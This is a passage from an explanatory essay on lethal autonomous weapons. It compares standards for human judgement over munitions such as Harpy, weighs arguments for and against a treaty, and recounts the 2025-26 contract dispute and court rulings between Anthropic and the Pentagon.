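| When must people judge the attack? | Before launch may be enough | For each individual attack |
| What must they know? | How the munition performs in such conditions, and the limits of its mission | Also what is around the object it will hit |
| May the munition choose the radar? | Yes, normally after senior officials have reviewed the weapon | Only if people can properly assess that attack in advance |
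| Is this mission acceptable? | Possibly | No |

Under the American standard, the commander exercises judgement by choosing the munition, the list of signals, the area and the time. This does not meet Article 36's standard, because nobody has considered the place where Harpy will explode. Harpy will attack a radar even if a clinic stands next to it, so it would also fail the tracking condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven.

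As PAX points out, users beside an older defensive weapon can notice when the surroundings change and switch it off. Harpy's operators may be far from the search zone and cannot call off its attack.

If the commander shrinks the circle to a radius of two kilometres (about 13 square kilometres), limits the mission to ten minutes and keeps a surveillance drone watching throughout, the staff can check every building in the area and confirm that no clinic is near a radar. They can cancel the launch if an ambulance arrives, but they cannot stop the attack once Harpy has left. The mission might now satisfy both standards, although a strict reader of Article 36's proposal could still object that the munition chooses the target and when to strike it. The practical disagreement is therefore over how large an area and how long a period a person's judgement can cover, and neither phrase sets a numerical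 limit.

### Testing the arguments

#### Dignity

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" since 2018, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Many people who share this view argue that a machine violates a person's dignity if it kills them for matching a pattern, because nobody has considered whether that person should die.

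But gunners who shell a trench don't consider each soldier in it either, and most people under fire would presumably choose whichever weapon was less likely to kill them. The dignity argument is strongest against weapons that people set off just by being near them. Most states already reject one such weapon, the anti-personnel mine, though mainly because mines maim civilians for decades after a war. The dignity argument would forbid a weapon even if it killed fewer civilians than human soldiers would. Accuracy tests can't settle whether that is right, because it depends on whether some ways of choosing whom to kill are wrong regardless of how many people die.

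#### Legal judgement, predictability and existing law

Treaty supporters say that only a person can judge whether expected civilian harm is excessive. This is a good argument for limiting where and for how long a weapon can operate, but a weaker one for banning autonomy altogether, because a commander can make that judgement in advance for a small area and a short period.

Russia replies that existing law applies in full to these weapons. That law forbids indiscriminate attacks, but it does not specify how much testing a weapon needs, how predictable it must be, or when a commander's judgement is out of date. The July draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, but In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not regard these as agreed legal terms.

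Existing law also differs between states. Turkey is not party to Additional Protocol I, the main treaty on the conduct of attacks, and it said in September that the word "must" in the report reflects only the duties each state already has. A protocol on autonomous weapons could give its members the same duties. If existing law were as clear as Russia claims, Russia would have little to lose from a treaty that restated it. Russia's real concern may be that talks on restating the law would turn into talks on new bans, as many supporters of a treaty hope.

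#### Military need and precision

Jamming gives armies a strong reason to want weapons that work without a radio link. But it doesn't justify rejecting the ICRC's proposal, which would allow a drone to follow the tank its pilot marked, and even to search for tanks in a suitable area. Armies would have to give up autonomous weapons that hunt infantry. That would be a real loss for an army short of soldiers, which might badly want a drone that could hold a trench line by itself.

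Russia also argues that autonomous weapons have large advantages that could reduce harm to civilians. Better guidance may well reduce that harm for some weapons. But nobody has published records showing that munitions that choose their own targets reduce it, and the armed forces that make this argument hold the data.

#### Escalation and accountability

The danger that automated forces will draw countries into a "flash war" is a good reason for rules, but the current proposals barely address it. The ICRC's limits would permit a battery that automatically fires back at missile launchers, because launchers are military by nature and often far from civilians. To prevent a flash war, states would need a different rule, such as requiring a person to approve any automated return of fire across a border.

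A treaty could improve accountability by requiring states to keep records, investigate failures and name the person who authorised each mission. Sparrow's responsibility gap would remain, because a treaty could not make a commander guilty of something they neither intended nor foresaw. The September report includes measures on responsibility, but France wants more work on how to apply them.

#### Verification and rivals

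Inspectors would find it much harder to check whether a drone chooses its own targets than to count missiles in silos, because an army could remove that function before an inspection and restore it with a software update. The experts' focus on capability doesn't solve this, since the capability may exist only in the code. Investigators might learn more from mission logs after a suspicious attack, if the army that launched it kept the logs and handed them over.

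Some weapons treaties work reasonably well without inspections. Armies have largely complied with the protocol on blinding lasers, which has no inspectors, but they never wanted those lasers very much. Autonomous drones are far more useful. The recent history of the mine ban is a warning to supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began to withdraw from the ban because Russia, which never joined, had become too threatening.

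The United States restricts its own autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09 without waiting for Russia to do the same, because commanders don't want weapons that hit their own side or act unpredictably. An army can keep limits that serve its own interests, such as realistic testing and small search areas, even if a rival cheats. A ban on weapons that target people would be harder to maintain, especially if those weapons proved decisive.

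Supporters could write their own treaty outside the CCW, as states did for mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Løvold thinks they now have to. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned in September against splitting the talks between forums, and South Korea and India shared that concern. A separate treaty could ban much more, but the United States, Russia and China probably wouldn't join. It might still affect them by making exports harder and discouraging allies from joining certain operations.

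### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The same argument arose in the United States over a contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and in February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept that wording.

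Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He said such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he did not object to them in principle. He had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable.

The department said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected instead to a company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. On this view, a commander should not have to wonder during a war whether a supplier approves.

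Both sides had a reasonable point. A supplier may know better than its customer where its product fails, and refusing to sell it for a dangerous purpose is ordinary commercial caution. But Congress and the courts are supposed to oversee the armed forces, and a company's executives do not answer to voters or soldiers. The department denied any plan to do what Anthropic's terms forbade, so the parties disagreed less about weapons than about whether a contract or the government's own policy should set the limit.

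That choice matters because a government can change its policy by itself. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline. The agreement allows the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but bars using them to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement but not human approval of each attack, and the department can rewrite it. OpenAI said it had other safeguards, such as running its models only in the cloud and not on the weapons themselves.

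#### The court rulings

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk. The law behind that label is meant mainly for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage or spying. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two statutes.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for publicly criticising its position, which would breach the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Her order did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or prevent it from choosing another supplier.

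On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined to suspend the designation under the other statute. The judges gave more weight to avoiding court interference in how the department obtains AI during a war than to the financial harm to one company. They agreed to hear the case quickly and scheduled arguments for 19 May.

Both rulings were provisional, and together they left Anthropic excluded from defence contracts but able to work for other agencies. Neither court decided whether a language model is reliable enough to control a weapon, or how much human control the law requires. In June the White House adopted the department's position as policy, instructing that no company may be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend.
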